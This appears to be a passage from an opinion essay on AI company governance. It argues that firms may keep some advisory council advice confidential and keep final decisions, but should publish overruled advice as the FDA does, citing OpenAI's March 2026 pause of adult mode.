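Companies have good reasons to keep some advice confidential. A competitor could copy an unreleased feature, and a teenager who knew which phrases trigger an alert could avoid them. Advisors may also speak more freely about a half-finished idea if they know nobody will quote them. Companies also understandably fear lawsuits, but secrecy for that reason protects the company more than its users.

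The case for companies keeping the final decision is stronger. Advisors meet staff only occasionally and aren't legally responsible for the product. Some of the choices aren't clinical, such as how much privacy a 17-year-old should have from her parents or whether adults may read erotica. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so someone has to choose between them.

The FDA's leaders also make the final decision, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains, but the agency still publishes the advice it overrules. When OpenAI put adult mode on hold in March 2026, it could likewise have published the council's objections and its own reply without giving up any control over the product.
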